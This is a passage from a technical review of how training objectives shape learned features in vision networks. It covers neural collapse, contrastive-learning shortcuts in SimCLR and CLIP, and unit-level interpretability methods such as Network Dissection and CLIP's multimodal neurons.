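AlexNet and VGG were probably far from this limit when their training ended. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 passes on 600 ImageNet images per class, without random crops or other changes to the images, whereas the original VGG trained for 74 passes with such changes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse seen on training images does not appear on test images, and that more collapse in training can go with worse results on both the original task and new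 ones. In Papyan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, test accuracy over the last phase of training rose from 47.3% to 50.1% for VGG-19 but fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured a milder form of the same tendency in normally trained networks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, and computed

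R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between images of the same class, and d_total is the average over all images. R² is 0 if classes overlap completely and 1 if each class has shrunk to a point. For vectors scaled to length 1, R² is the share of the variance that class membership accounts for, so it measures how salient the class is.

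They then fitted linear probes to the frozen networks on eight other datasets. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for five of the losses on three of the datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Car models | Food | Pet breeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 92.0 |
| Sigmoid (a separate yes/no question per class) | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 73.4 | 92.5 |
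| Softmax with a penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 92.3 |
| Softmax over cosine similarities | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 84.7 |

Losses that separated the ImageNet classes more gave features that were less useful for other classes. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation (R²) and average probe accuracy was −0.93. The exception was the pet breeds dataset, where features specialised for ImageNet's classes still work because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

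The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only the temperature of the softmax over cosine similarities. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation (R²) from 0.236 to 0.770 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, while accuracy on car models fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of nine losses that class separation, or something closely tied to it, makes features less transferable. Using cosine similarities, as CLIP does, therefore doesn't by itself preserve differences within a class.

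The choice among these losses mainly changed the last third of the network, and it made little difference when Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the weights on the new task. With ordinary softmax cross-entropy, about two thirds of the variance in the features lay within classes. Training did not remove this variation, even though the loss does not reward it. An ImageNet classifier can therefore contain information about a dog's surroundings even when its labels do not require it.

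### Shortcuts in contrastive training

Contrastive training can also discard features. It rewards any feature that identifies the matching pair, so once an easy feature does this, learning harder ones lowers the loss only slightly. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) demonstrated this with SimCLR by adding easy features to images.

In one experiment, researchers pasted copies of a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph. The two altered versions of a photograph that SimCLR learned to match showed the same digit, so the digit helped to match them. The more distinct digits the researchers used, the better a linear probe recovered the digit from SimCLR's vectors and the worse it recovered the ImageNet class. A ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels was almost unaffected, because the digit did not help to predict them.

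In another experiment, each image contained two digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other up to 80. The table gives probe accuracy on the small digit, in percent.

| Training | Other digit 20 pixels wide | Other digit 80 pixels wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7 | 20.3 |
| None (random weights) | 16.5 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit beyond what random weights provide. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% at both temperatures.

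Larger batches help only a little. Chen and colleagues gave each image a random number, stored in extra channels and identical in both copies of the image. Fewer than 15 random bits (yes/no values) were enough to make a network trained on small photographs ignore the visible image completely. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so the batch has to double in size to compensate. They estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion. CLIP's batch is 2¹⁵ pairs. If each image and its caption shared 20 random bits, only about 3% of images would have the same bits as another image in the batch, so the loss would reward little besides matching those bits.

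Robinson and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions as before, some encoders that reach the lowest possible loss keep a given feature and others discard it. The loss itself is therefore at least partly responsible for discarded features. The team also trained 33 SimCLR networks on Hermann and Lampinen's images of coloured, textured shapes. Networks with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. With the same images and pairs, a higher temperature favoured colour, and a lower one favoured shape and texture at the expense of colour.

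These experiments used no text. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues ran the corresponding test with captions in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024). They gave each image a unique number, pasted it into the image as handwritten digits, and added the same number to the end of its captions. They then tested how often the networks ranked a correct caption first for an image without a number.

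| Network and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, further trained on Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| CLIP, further trained on MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% |
| VSE++, trained from scratch on Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| VSE++, trained from scratch on MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% |

VSE++, a smaller image-caption network, learned only the numbers. CLIP was less accurate after the extra training than before it, so it had lost features it already had. Both networks scored perfectly when the test images and captions included the numbers. Numbers in only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the harm did not come simply from the digits covering part of the picture.

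A unique number on every image is an extreme case. Web images sometimes show words that their captions repeat, and those words could serve as a similar shortcut, but they don't identify every pair. Bleeker and colleagues also varied the number of bits and found that accuracy without the numbers fell gradually as the numbers became more distinctive. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects feature suppression to the observation that CLIP produces implausibly similar vectors for some images with different content.

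Adding a second objective helped only partly. One method, which also required the caption's vector to predict a separate language model's vector for the same caption, raised VSE++ from 0.1% to 24.7% on Flickr30k. Another method, proposed by Robinson and colleagues, weakens the features the network is currently using to identify pairs. It raised CLIP from 57.9% to 73.8% in a matched comparison on Flickr30k but did not improve VSE++.

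Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that goes further than their experiments. Suppose one caption of an image mentions a red car and another mentions that the car is on a street. According to the theorem, contrastive training never produces an image vector that contains everything the captions mention. But they assume that training keeps only what the image shares with the caption being matched, and they acknowledge that no explicit term in the loss forces this compression. Including "red" in the image vector also lowers the loss whenever the first caption is being matched and the batch contains cars of other colours.

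*Multi-Marginal Inverse Optimal Transport for Contrastive Learning Via Explicit Anchor-Positive-Negative Coupling* (2026) cites a more favourable theoretical analysis, in which optimising a contrastive loss yields vectors that approximately keep all the information relating images to their captions. The experiments with added digits and numbers show that actual training can fall far short of this when an easy feature is available.

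### What theory says about detailed captions

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed when caption matching leads a network to use an object instead of its usual background. In their model, an image and its caption are two linear transformations of the same list of underlying features, such as "cow" and "grass", with some noise added. The encoders are linear too. A simpler loss replaces the softmax: it adds up the similarities of mismatched pairs, subtracts those of true pairs and penalises large weights. After training, the similarity between an image with feature values aᵢ and a caption with feature values bⱼ is approximately

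similarity ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ

up to a constant factor. Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature i in the training images varies together with feature j in the captions. A feature gets a large weight if it varies a lot and the captions record how it varies. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that training on the CLIP loss amounts to a singular value decomposition of such a matrix, which finds the directions in which images and captions vary together most strongly.

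Xue and colleagues applied this to photographs of cows, which vary in appearance but nearly always stand on similar green grass. In their model, the class is +1 or −1, and the cow feature equals the class plus random variation with variance 1. The grass feature has almost no variation and nearly always matches the class in training. A supervised classifier relies mostly on the grass because it varies less. When the background no longer depends on the class, the classifier's accuracy is at most 67%, and at most 33% on images where the cow and grass features don't match.

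With caption matching, the variation in the cow feature raises its weight to 2, while the weight of the grass feature stays near 1. Zero-shot accuracy is then at least 81% (the maximum for any model is 85%), and it is 69% on images where the cow and grass features conflict. The higher cow weight requires captions that describe the individual cow. If captions mention only the category, the weight falls to 1, and the formula gives 50% accuracy on the images with conflicting features. Describing variations in the grass makes almost no difference.

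A second model concerns features that captions mention in passing. Suppose all training photographs of the class "tree" show green leaves, but some photographs of wolves have bare trees in the background. A caption that mentions the bare tree is evidence that trees need not be green, whereas the label "wolf" is not. Xue and colleagues proved that caption matching can reach 100% accuracy on trees of any colour if there are enough classes and the captions mention such details often enough. Below a threshold, accuracy is at most 50%. Captions that contain only the class name have no advantage over labels.

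Perfect caption matching can require many classes. In one example, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and features are a third as strong when they appear in the background. Supervised accuracy is at most 60%. The condition for perfect caption matching is then more than 3,584 classes if captions mention everything. With twice as many classes, captions must mention each background feature about half the time. ImageNet has too few classes to meet this condition, but web captions may cover enough.

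Part of the advantage in the cow example comes from how the model defines zero-shot classification. It places the text for each class at the class's true centre, where grass averages out to zero, so the text already excludes the grass. The supervised classifier doesn't have this help, which could explain why captions that mention only the category still give 50% on the difficult images, compared with at most 33% for the supervised classifier. The further rise to 69% comes from the detail in the captions. The result applies only to zero-shot classification, because fitting a linear probe on labelled images brings back the reliance on grass.

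The simplified linear loss also omits the mechanism behind the shortcuts. Under the softmax loss, the gradient from a pair shrinks once the network identifies that pair. Under the linear loss it doesn't shrink, so every feature that images and captions share keeps a weight in proportion to how strongly it varies in both. The linear model therefore can't reproduce cases where an easy feature suppresses a harder one, as the pasted digits did in SimCLR, and its guarantees may not hold when such an easy feature is present.

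Xue and colleagues tested their predictions with handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and in training the background colour matched the group 99.5% of the time. The captions were pairs of numbers for digit and colour. Caption matching was more robust than supervised training when the captions specified the exact digit, but lost much of that robustness when they specified only the group. Specifying the exact shade of the background had little effect. They also trained on photographs with real captions, using the usual CLIP loss but leaving out comparisons between each image and the captions of other images in the same class. Robustness fell, as their analysis predicts. When an image of a dog isn't compared with captions of other dogs, learning the details that distinguish one dog from another does less to reduce the loss.

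## What units in AlexNet and VGG respond to

Researchers study a unit by searching for images, or parts of images, that raise its output value, or activation. In AlexNet and VGG, units in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, units in middle layers to textures, and units in late layers to parts of objects and whole objects. Some units in every layer fit no clear description, and units that do fit one often respond to other things as well.

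### From edges to objects

AlexNet's first-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can display each of the layer's 96 filters as a small colour picture. Most show a bar or an edge at some angle, or a patch of colour. Many other networks learn similar filters. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) likens them to oriented bandpass filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and angle.

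Weights in later layers apply to channels instead of pixels, so displaying them reveals little. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used images instead. They trained a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet, ran the validation images through it and picked out the nine that produced the highest activation in a unit. To find which part of each image mattered, they traced the activation back to the pixels with a procedure they called a deconvolutional network:

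1. Keep the one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
2. Wherever the network applied max-pooling, return each value to the position that held the maximum for this image.
3. Set negative values to zero.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the patch it came from.
5. Repeat for each earlier layer until the result is a picture.

The pictures grew more specific with depth:

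- Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to lettering.
- Layer 4 had units for dogs' faces and birds' legs.
- Layer 5 had units for entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus group the lettering with the textures, so this unit differs from the CLIP units that respond to both a thing and its written name. A network with units for objects doesn't necessarily classify by shape, since ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture.

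Some properties of AlexNet's features came from its architecture rather than its labels. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and its second layer showed artefacts because the first-layer filters move four pixels at a time. Replacing these with 7 × 7 pixel filters that move two pixels at a time removed the artefacts and improved accuracy, with the same labels and images.

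Later units can respond to larger things partly because they draw on a larger area of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured this area in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) by covering an 11 × 11 pixel patch at each of about 5,000 positions per image and recording where this changed a unit's activation. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the area averaged 18 pixels wide after the first layer and 70 after the fifth, where the architecture would allow 195. An input image is about 224 pixels wide, so if a dog fills the picture, a late "dog" unit probably responds to its head or another part rather than the whole animal.

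Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network represents the same part consistently across different animals. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and compared which units' activations rose and which fell. At layer 5, their measure of inconsistency was 0.067 for covering the right eye and 0.107 for covering random regions. At layer 7, the second fully connected layer, the scores were almost equal, at 0.069 and 0.073. They suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with training on labels that reward telling breeds apart more than locating eyes.

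### What the pictures leave out

The nine images that activate a unit most strongly can be misleading about what it responds to. For one layer-5 unit that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the images seemed to have little in common, but tracing the activation back to the pixels showed that the unit responded to grass in the background, not the objects in the foreground. Nine images are also a tiny fraction of the 50,000 in the validation set, and a unit that responds most strongly to dogs may respond fairly strongly to many other things.

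The traced pictures depend on the image as well as on the unit, because the positions of the maxima come from that image. The method needs these positions, which the max-pooling layers in AlexNet and VGG provide. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) notes that the method does not always work well in networks without max-pooling, and proposes a modified version for them.

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, needs no photographs. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and changes the pixels so that the activation rises. Many repetitions produce an image that drives the unit strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, treat this as a search with a penalty on unnatural-looking images. In simplified form, the result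 is

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is larger for less natural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search tends to produce patterns that look like noise. With it, some of what looks meaningful in the picture may come from R instead of the unit.

Zeiler and Fergus also objected that an earlier version of the method needs a carefully chosen starting image, and that a single best image doesn't show how much the input can vary before the unit stops responding. A unit that responds to dogs in any pose could produce the same picture as one that responds to dogs in only one pose.

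Both kinds of visualization depend on a viewer to interpret them. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls this a major limitation, because the viewers are usually the people who developed the method. Describing single units can also understate what a layer contains. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from the activations of whole layers and found that several layers retain photographically accurate information, even where single units look like detectors for general categories.

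### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with labelled images. Their method tests each unit as a detector for each of a fixed list of concepts:

1. **Concepts.** Bau and colleagues merged five datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts. These are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, while textures and scenes apply to a whole image.
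2. **Threshold.** For each unit, the program finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. **Mask.** The program enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the image and marks the area where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. **Overlap.** For each concept, it divides the area that the mask and the concept share by the area that either covers. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).
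5. **Cut-off.** A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest score.
6. **Count.** The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Bau and colleagues call these unique detectors, so fifteen units for dogs add one to the score.

With M for a unit's mask, L for the area labelled with a concept, and the sums taken over images, the overlap score is

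IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the unit's mask and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 of them, since 77 / (2,000 − 77) is just over 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

The fixed mask size also makes detectors for common colours hard to identify. The mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so even a perfect detector for a colour that covers 10% of them scores only about 0.05. A detector for a colour that covers more than 12.5% can't pass.

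With a low cut-off, almost any direction in the layer might match some concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the vectors of AlexNet's fifth layer. A random rotation replaces the 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. It preserves all the information, because the next layer could undo it. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if concepts were equally common in all directions. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops.

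Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed that rotation need not harm classification. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes and retrained the layers above, reaching 51.9% accuracy without rotation and 51.7% with it. Rotation also reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Units therefore match concepts more often than random directions do. But the test covered only random directions, so directions chosen on purpose, such as those of a linear probe, might match a concept better than any unit does.

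### Counts by layer and type

Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchen or coast. Crowd workers looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and judged whether a short description written by another person was valid. The table shows how many units had a valid description, what the descriptions were about, and how often the workers also accepted Network Dissection's label.

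| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
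| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The table broadly supports Zeiler and Fergus's progression in a network with different labels. Colours dominate the first layer and objects dominate the last, though objects already outnumber textures in layer 3. The automatic labels are least reliable in the first layer, but even in layer 5 raters rejected 29% of them.

These are counts of units, and several units may share a concept. MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, published counts of both units and concepts. *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the totals for the third layer of the same kind of network, and *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives them for the fifth layer after extended training. The fifth layer has fewer units but covers more concepts. Much of the third layer's list repeats units for grass, trees and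 sky, which Broden classes as objects although colour and texture may be enough to detect them.

Training increased the variety of concepts more than the number of matching units. Early in training, MIT CSAIL counted 88 matching units in the fifth layer, close to the 99 it counted later, but they covered only 29 concepts. MIT CSAIL also counted 49 matches for 17 concepts in a fully rotated fourth layer, where the texture "grid" recurred especially often. Units can therefore match some concepts, particularly textures, without being special directions.

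Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 with that of other networks. VGG had more unique detectors than AlexNet but fewer than the deeper ResNet and DenseNet. In VGG, as in the other architectures, later layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the two best VGG units for each of house, dog, train, plant and aeroplane had overlap scores between 0.058 and 0.205. Most of these scores were well above the cut-off, but all were far from a close match.

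VGG's lead over AlexNet may come partly from width, since its last convolutional layer has 512 units and AlexNet's has 256. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers, the network gained many unique detectors while its accuracy stayed about the same. Width can explain at most part of the lead, because VGG also had the most unique detectors per unit of any architecture they tested. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. The original AlexNet and VGG don't use it, but most later convolutional networks do, so comparisons with those networks involve batch normalization as well as depth.

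### How the training task changes the detectors

Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205. They ran about 200,000 images through both, half centred on objects and half showing scenes, and took the 100 images that activated each layer most. The two networks differed little in early layers but a great deal in late ones. After the second layer's pooling step, ImageNet images made up 55% of this set for the ImageNet network and 47% for the Places network. In the second fully connected layer, they made up 78% and 24%, respectively.

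The fifth layer of the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and others for dogs' bodies and legs, as expected from training labels that included 120 dog breeds. The Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each responding to a different type of lamp. Its labels were scenes rather than these objects, but objects help to identify scenes. Of its 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

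Two further tests support the view that scene labels made these objects useful. Zhou and colleagues took correctly classified images and repeatedly removed the labelled segment that lowered the correct class's score least, until the classification changed. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, and paintings in 81% of art galleries. They also counted the units that detected each object and compared this number with the object's frequency and its usefulness, measured as the number of scene types it helped most to identify. The number of units correlated more strongly with usefulness (0.84) than with frequency (0.54), although the two measures overlap.

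With Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues extended the comparison to networks that learned without human labels. All the networks used AlexNet or a close variant. Training on Places365, which has 365 scene types, produced the largest number of unique detectors, followed by Places205 and then ImageNet. Self-supervised training produced many texture detectors but few object detectors, and no self-supervised network came close to the total for networks trained on scene or object labels. MIT CSAIL counted 21 concepts in the fifth layer of a network trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame. It counted 16 and 13 in two networks trained on how the view changes as a camera moves, compared with 61 in the Places205 network after extended training.

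The type of self-supervised task also affected which detectors a network learned. The sound network had detectors for people's heads and for cars, both of which help to predict sounds. A network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input contained no colour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the method rarely finds colour detectors in late layers. Its labels for the fifth layer of a Places network included only one colour, although people had described 12 units in that layer as colour units.

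Retraining shows the same effect within one network. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training the ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer still responded to the same concept afterwards. Two dog units became units for horses and cows, and a white-dog unit became a waterfall unit. Most of the 117 units that changed moved to a visually similar concept, 47 to one with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture.

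None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the labels, because Places and ImageNet contain different photographs and several self-supervised networks learned from video. The counting method may also favour scene training. Broden includes 468 scenes, and Places networks are trained to tell scenes apart, while the ImageNet network's fifteen units for different sorts of dog add only one to its score because they count as a single concept. The ranking is good evidence that the training task and images together shape the detectors, but not that scene labels produce a richer representation than object labels.

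Training with text can also produce object detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, together with a language network, to write captions for photographs from the COCO dataset. Many object detectors emerged in the ResNet's last convolutional layer. This fits the pattern, since the captions name objects, but the network learned to write captions, whereas CLIP learns to match them with images.

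### Training with only a few classes

If labels determine which detectors are useful, training with far fewer labels might give a poorer representation. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They kept the images the same but replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64 broad ones, then measured how closely the resulting representations resembled those of humans and monkeys.

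To make the broad classes, Mehta and Bonner computed a vector for every ImageNet image with a trained network, such as AlexNet or CLIP. They found the direction along which the vectors varied most and split the images at the median, which gave two classes. Splitting at the median of the next direction as well gave four, and so on up to 64. CLIP's first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. They then trained three new AlexNet-style networks from random weights on each set of labels. The architecture, images and training settings stayed the same, except for the size of the final layer.

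They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people, electrode recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million judgements in which people chose the odd one out of three object pictures. For each network, they ranked every pair of images by how far apart the two images were, and correlated this ranking with the one from the brain data or the judgements.

Training on eight classes was enough to make networks at least as similar to high-level visual areas of the brain as networks trained on 1,000 classes, and the eight-class networks agreed clearly better with human judgements. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people more closely than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the 1,854 object concepts, and it also scored higher than CLIP and DINOv3 (a recent self-supervised model trained only on images). Training on 10,000 images with broad classes gave closer agreement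 with human judgements than training on the whole set with 1,000 classes. The advantage over 1,000 classes also appeared in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and a vision transformer, though Mehta and Bonner trained only one network of each type per set of labels.

The choice of classes mattered as well as their number. Networks trained on broad classes made from raw pixel values resembled the high-level visual areas less than an untrained network did. The good results may therefore depend on CLIP's knowledge. An eight-class label carries at most three bits, but CLIP had learned where to draw the boundaries between classes from 400 million image-text pairs.

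Two controls avoided pretrained vectors. In the first, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by combining three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes matched 1,000-class training on the brain scans and exceeded it on human judgements, but did slightly worse than training on the classes from CLIP. In the second, they used broad classes from WordNet. Training needed 10 of these classes to beat 1,000-class training on human judgements and 57 to beat it on brain scans. The benefit therefore doesn't require a pretrained network, but whether eight classes are enough depends on how they are chosen.

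Coarse training had a clear advantage in Mehta and Bonner's main comparison, which used distances between images. When they instead fitted a weighted sum of the network's features to predict each point in the brain scans, coarse training approached the 1,000-class result at 8 classes and matched it at 32, but had no clear advantage. Broad labels thus seem to make distinctions such as animal versus vehicle more prominent rather than easier to decode. A 1,000-class network already contains those distinctions, but they account for less of the distance between its images.

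Mehta and Bonner did not examine single units, so their results do not show whether an eight-class network has detectors for dogs or lamps. They also accept that recognising fine categories requires more than broad labels. The similarities a network computes between objects can closely match human judgments even if it cannot distinguish a whippet from an Italian greyhound.

### Whether the detectors are selective and whether the network uses them

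A unit can match a concept without being selective for it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet's units, including the precision of a unit's strongest responses. They found that precision gives misleadingly high estimates because it ignores images of the same class that the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose 1,000 out of 50,000 images show dogs, and a unit responds strongly to 60 images, of which 54 show dogs. Its precision is 90%, but its hit rate, the share of dog images it detects, is only 5.4%. If the threshold were lowered until the unit detected half the dog images, it might also respond to 5% of the other images, for a total of 500 images with dogs and 2,450 without.

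Gale and colleagues found that even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. A low hit rate alone is a weak objection to calling a unit an object detector when a network has several units for one object, as with the six lamp units, since each may respond to only some lamps. False alarms are a stronger objection because they mean that a high activation does not reliably indicate the object.

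Network Dissection's results also suggest that a unit may score well for a concept without detecting it specifically. MIT CSAIL found that very early in training, 166 of the 384 units in AlexNet's fourth layer passed the cut-off, but they covered only 20 concepts. Many were labelled "grass", with overlap scores as high as 0.14. In the fifth layer after extended training, by contrast, the units for house, sink, pool table and bus scored only about 0.05. Grass is green, finely textured and often fills a large part of an image, so a unit may match it well by responding to colour or texture alone.

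The unit that responds most strongly to an image does not always show what the network relies on to classify it. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across test images and recorded the activation of the strongest layer-5 unit and the probability of the correct class. Covering a Pomeranian's face lowered both, and the network's output changed to "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In an image of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct class most.

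Removing a unit tests more directly whether the network relies on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicted how much removing the unit lowered overall accuracy, but was a good predictor of the damage to individual classes. Both findings can hold because overall accuracy averages over all classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on 5 of 1,000 classes and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points.

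*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that the units in a scene classifier whose removal reduced accuracy on the most output classes were also those that best matched human concepts. The matches are therefore unlikely to be mere by-products of training. But removing a unit eliminates all of its responses, including those outside the labelled concept, so the loss of accuracy can't show that the network used the concept itself.

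## What units in CLIP respond to

CLIP's image encoder has units for birds, dogs and string instruments, much like the object detectors in AlexNet and VGG. It also has units that each respond to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. Earlier studies of ImageNet classifiers had not reported such units.

### Multimodal units

A unit is multimodal if it activates strongly for photographs of a thing, drawings of it, and pictures of its written name. It must also activate less for photographs, drawings and names of other things, or a unit that responded to everything would qualify. The image encoder receives the written name as pixels, so the text encoder plays no role.

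The idea comes from neuroscience, where Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 single neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person. According to OpenAI, the most famous of them responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to the text "Halle Berry", but not to other names. It also responded to photographs of her disguised as Catwoman, according to *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022).

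In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar units in CLIP. They mainly studied the last convolutional layer of a version whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. The table compares this model's "Spider-Man" unit with the Halle Berry neuron and with a unit from Inception v1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

| Image shown | Halle Berry neuron (human) | Spider-Man unit (CLIP) | Person unit (Inception v1) |
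| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Halle Berry, with or without costume | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | people's faces |
| Drawings | sketches of Halle Berry | comics of Spider-Man, spider icons | no significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | no significant response |

The Halle Berry neuron fits the definition, but the Spider-Man unit fits it only loosely, because a spider and a superhero are different things that share part of a name. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topics, which cover a main subject and, more weakly, whatever people associate with it.

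The Inception unit is weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers in general, because it is a single unit and it detects any person, whereas the other two respond to something specific. A closer comparison would test whether any unit responds to photographs, drawings and the written name of something that ImageNet labels, such as a piano. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier networks may contain multimodal units that nobody has found.

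An experimental version of CLIP that learned to write captions instead of matching them to images had features that looked similar to those of standard CLIP. Multimodal units therefore probably don't depend specifically on the contrastive loss. They may result from training on captions, or from the web images, which include many more drawings and much more lettering than ImageNet.

Choksi and colleagues tested whether networks trained with text resemble the human hippocampus, where neuroscientists have found cells like the Halle Berry neuron. They used brain scans of five people looking at 50 images to compare which images produced similar responses in each network and each brain region. As a group, networks trained on images with text matched the hippocampus better than image-only networks did. But the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 was not statistically significant, and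 the hippocampus gave a usable signal only when the analysis kept the 30 most active points. The scans also can't resolve single neurons, so the result is weak evidence about whether CLIP's units work like the Halle Berry neuron.

### Families of units

For each unit, Goh and colleagues examined the images that activated it most, the English words that activated it most when drawn as pictures, and feature visualizations. Ordinary feature visualization works poorly for a unit that responds to several kinds of image, because the search either mixes them into one confusing picture or shows only one of them. The team therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the search towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or architecture:

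1. Collect images of the theme and train a linear probe on a lower layer to tell them from other images.
2. Search for the image x that maximises f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ).

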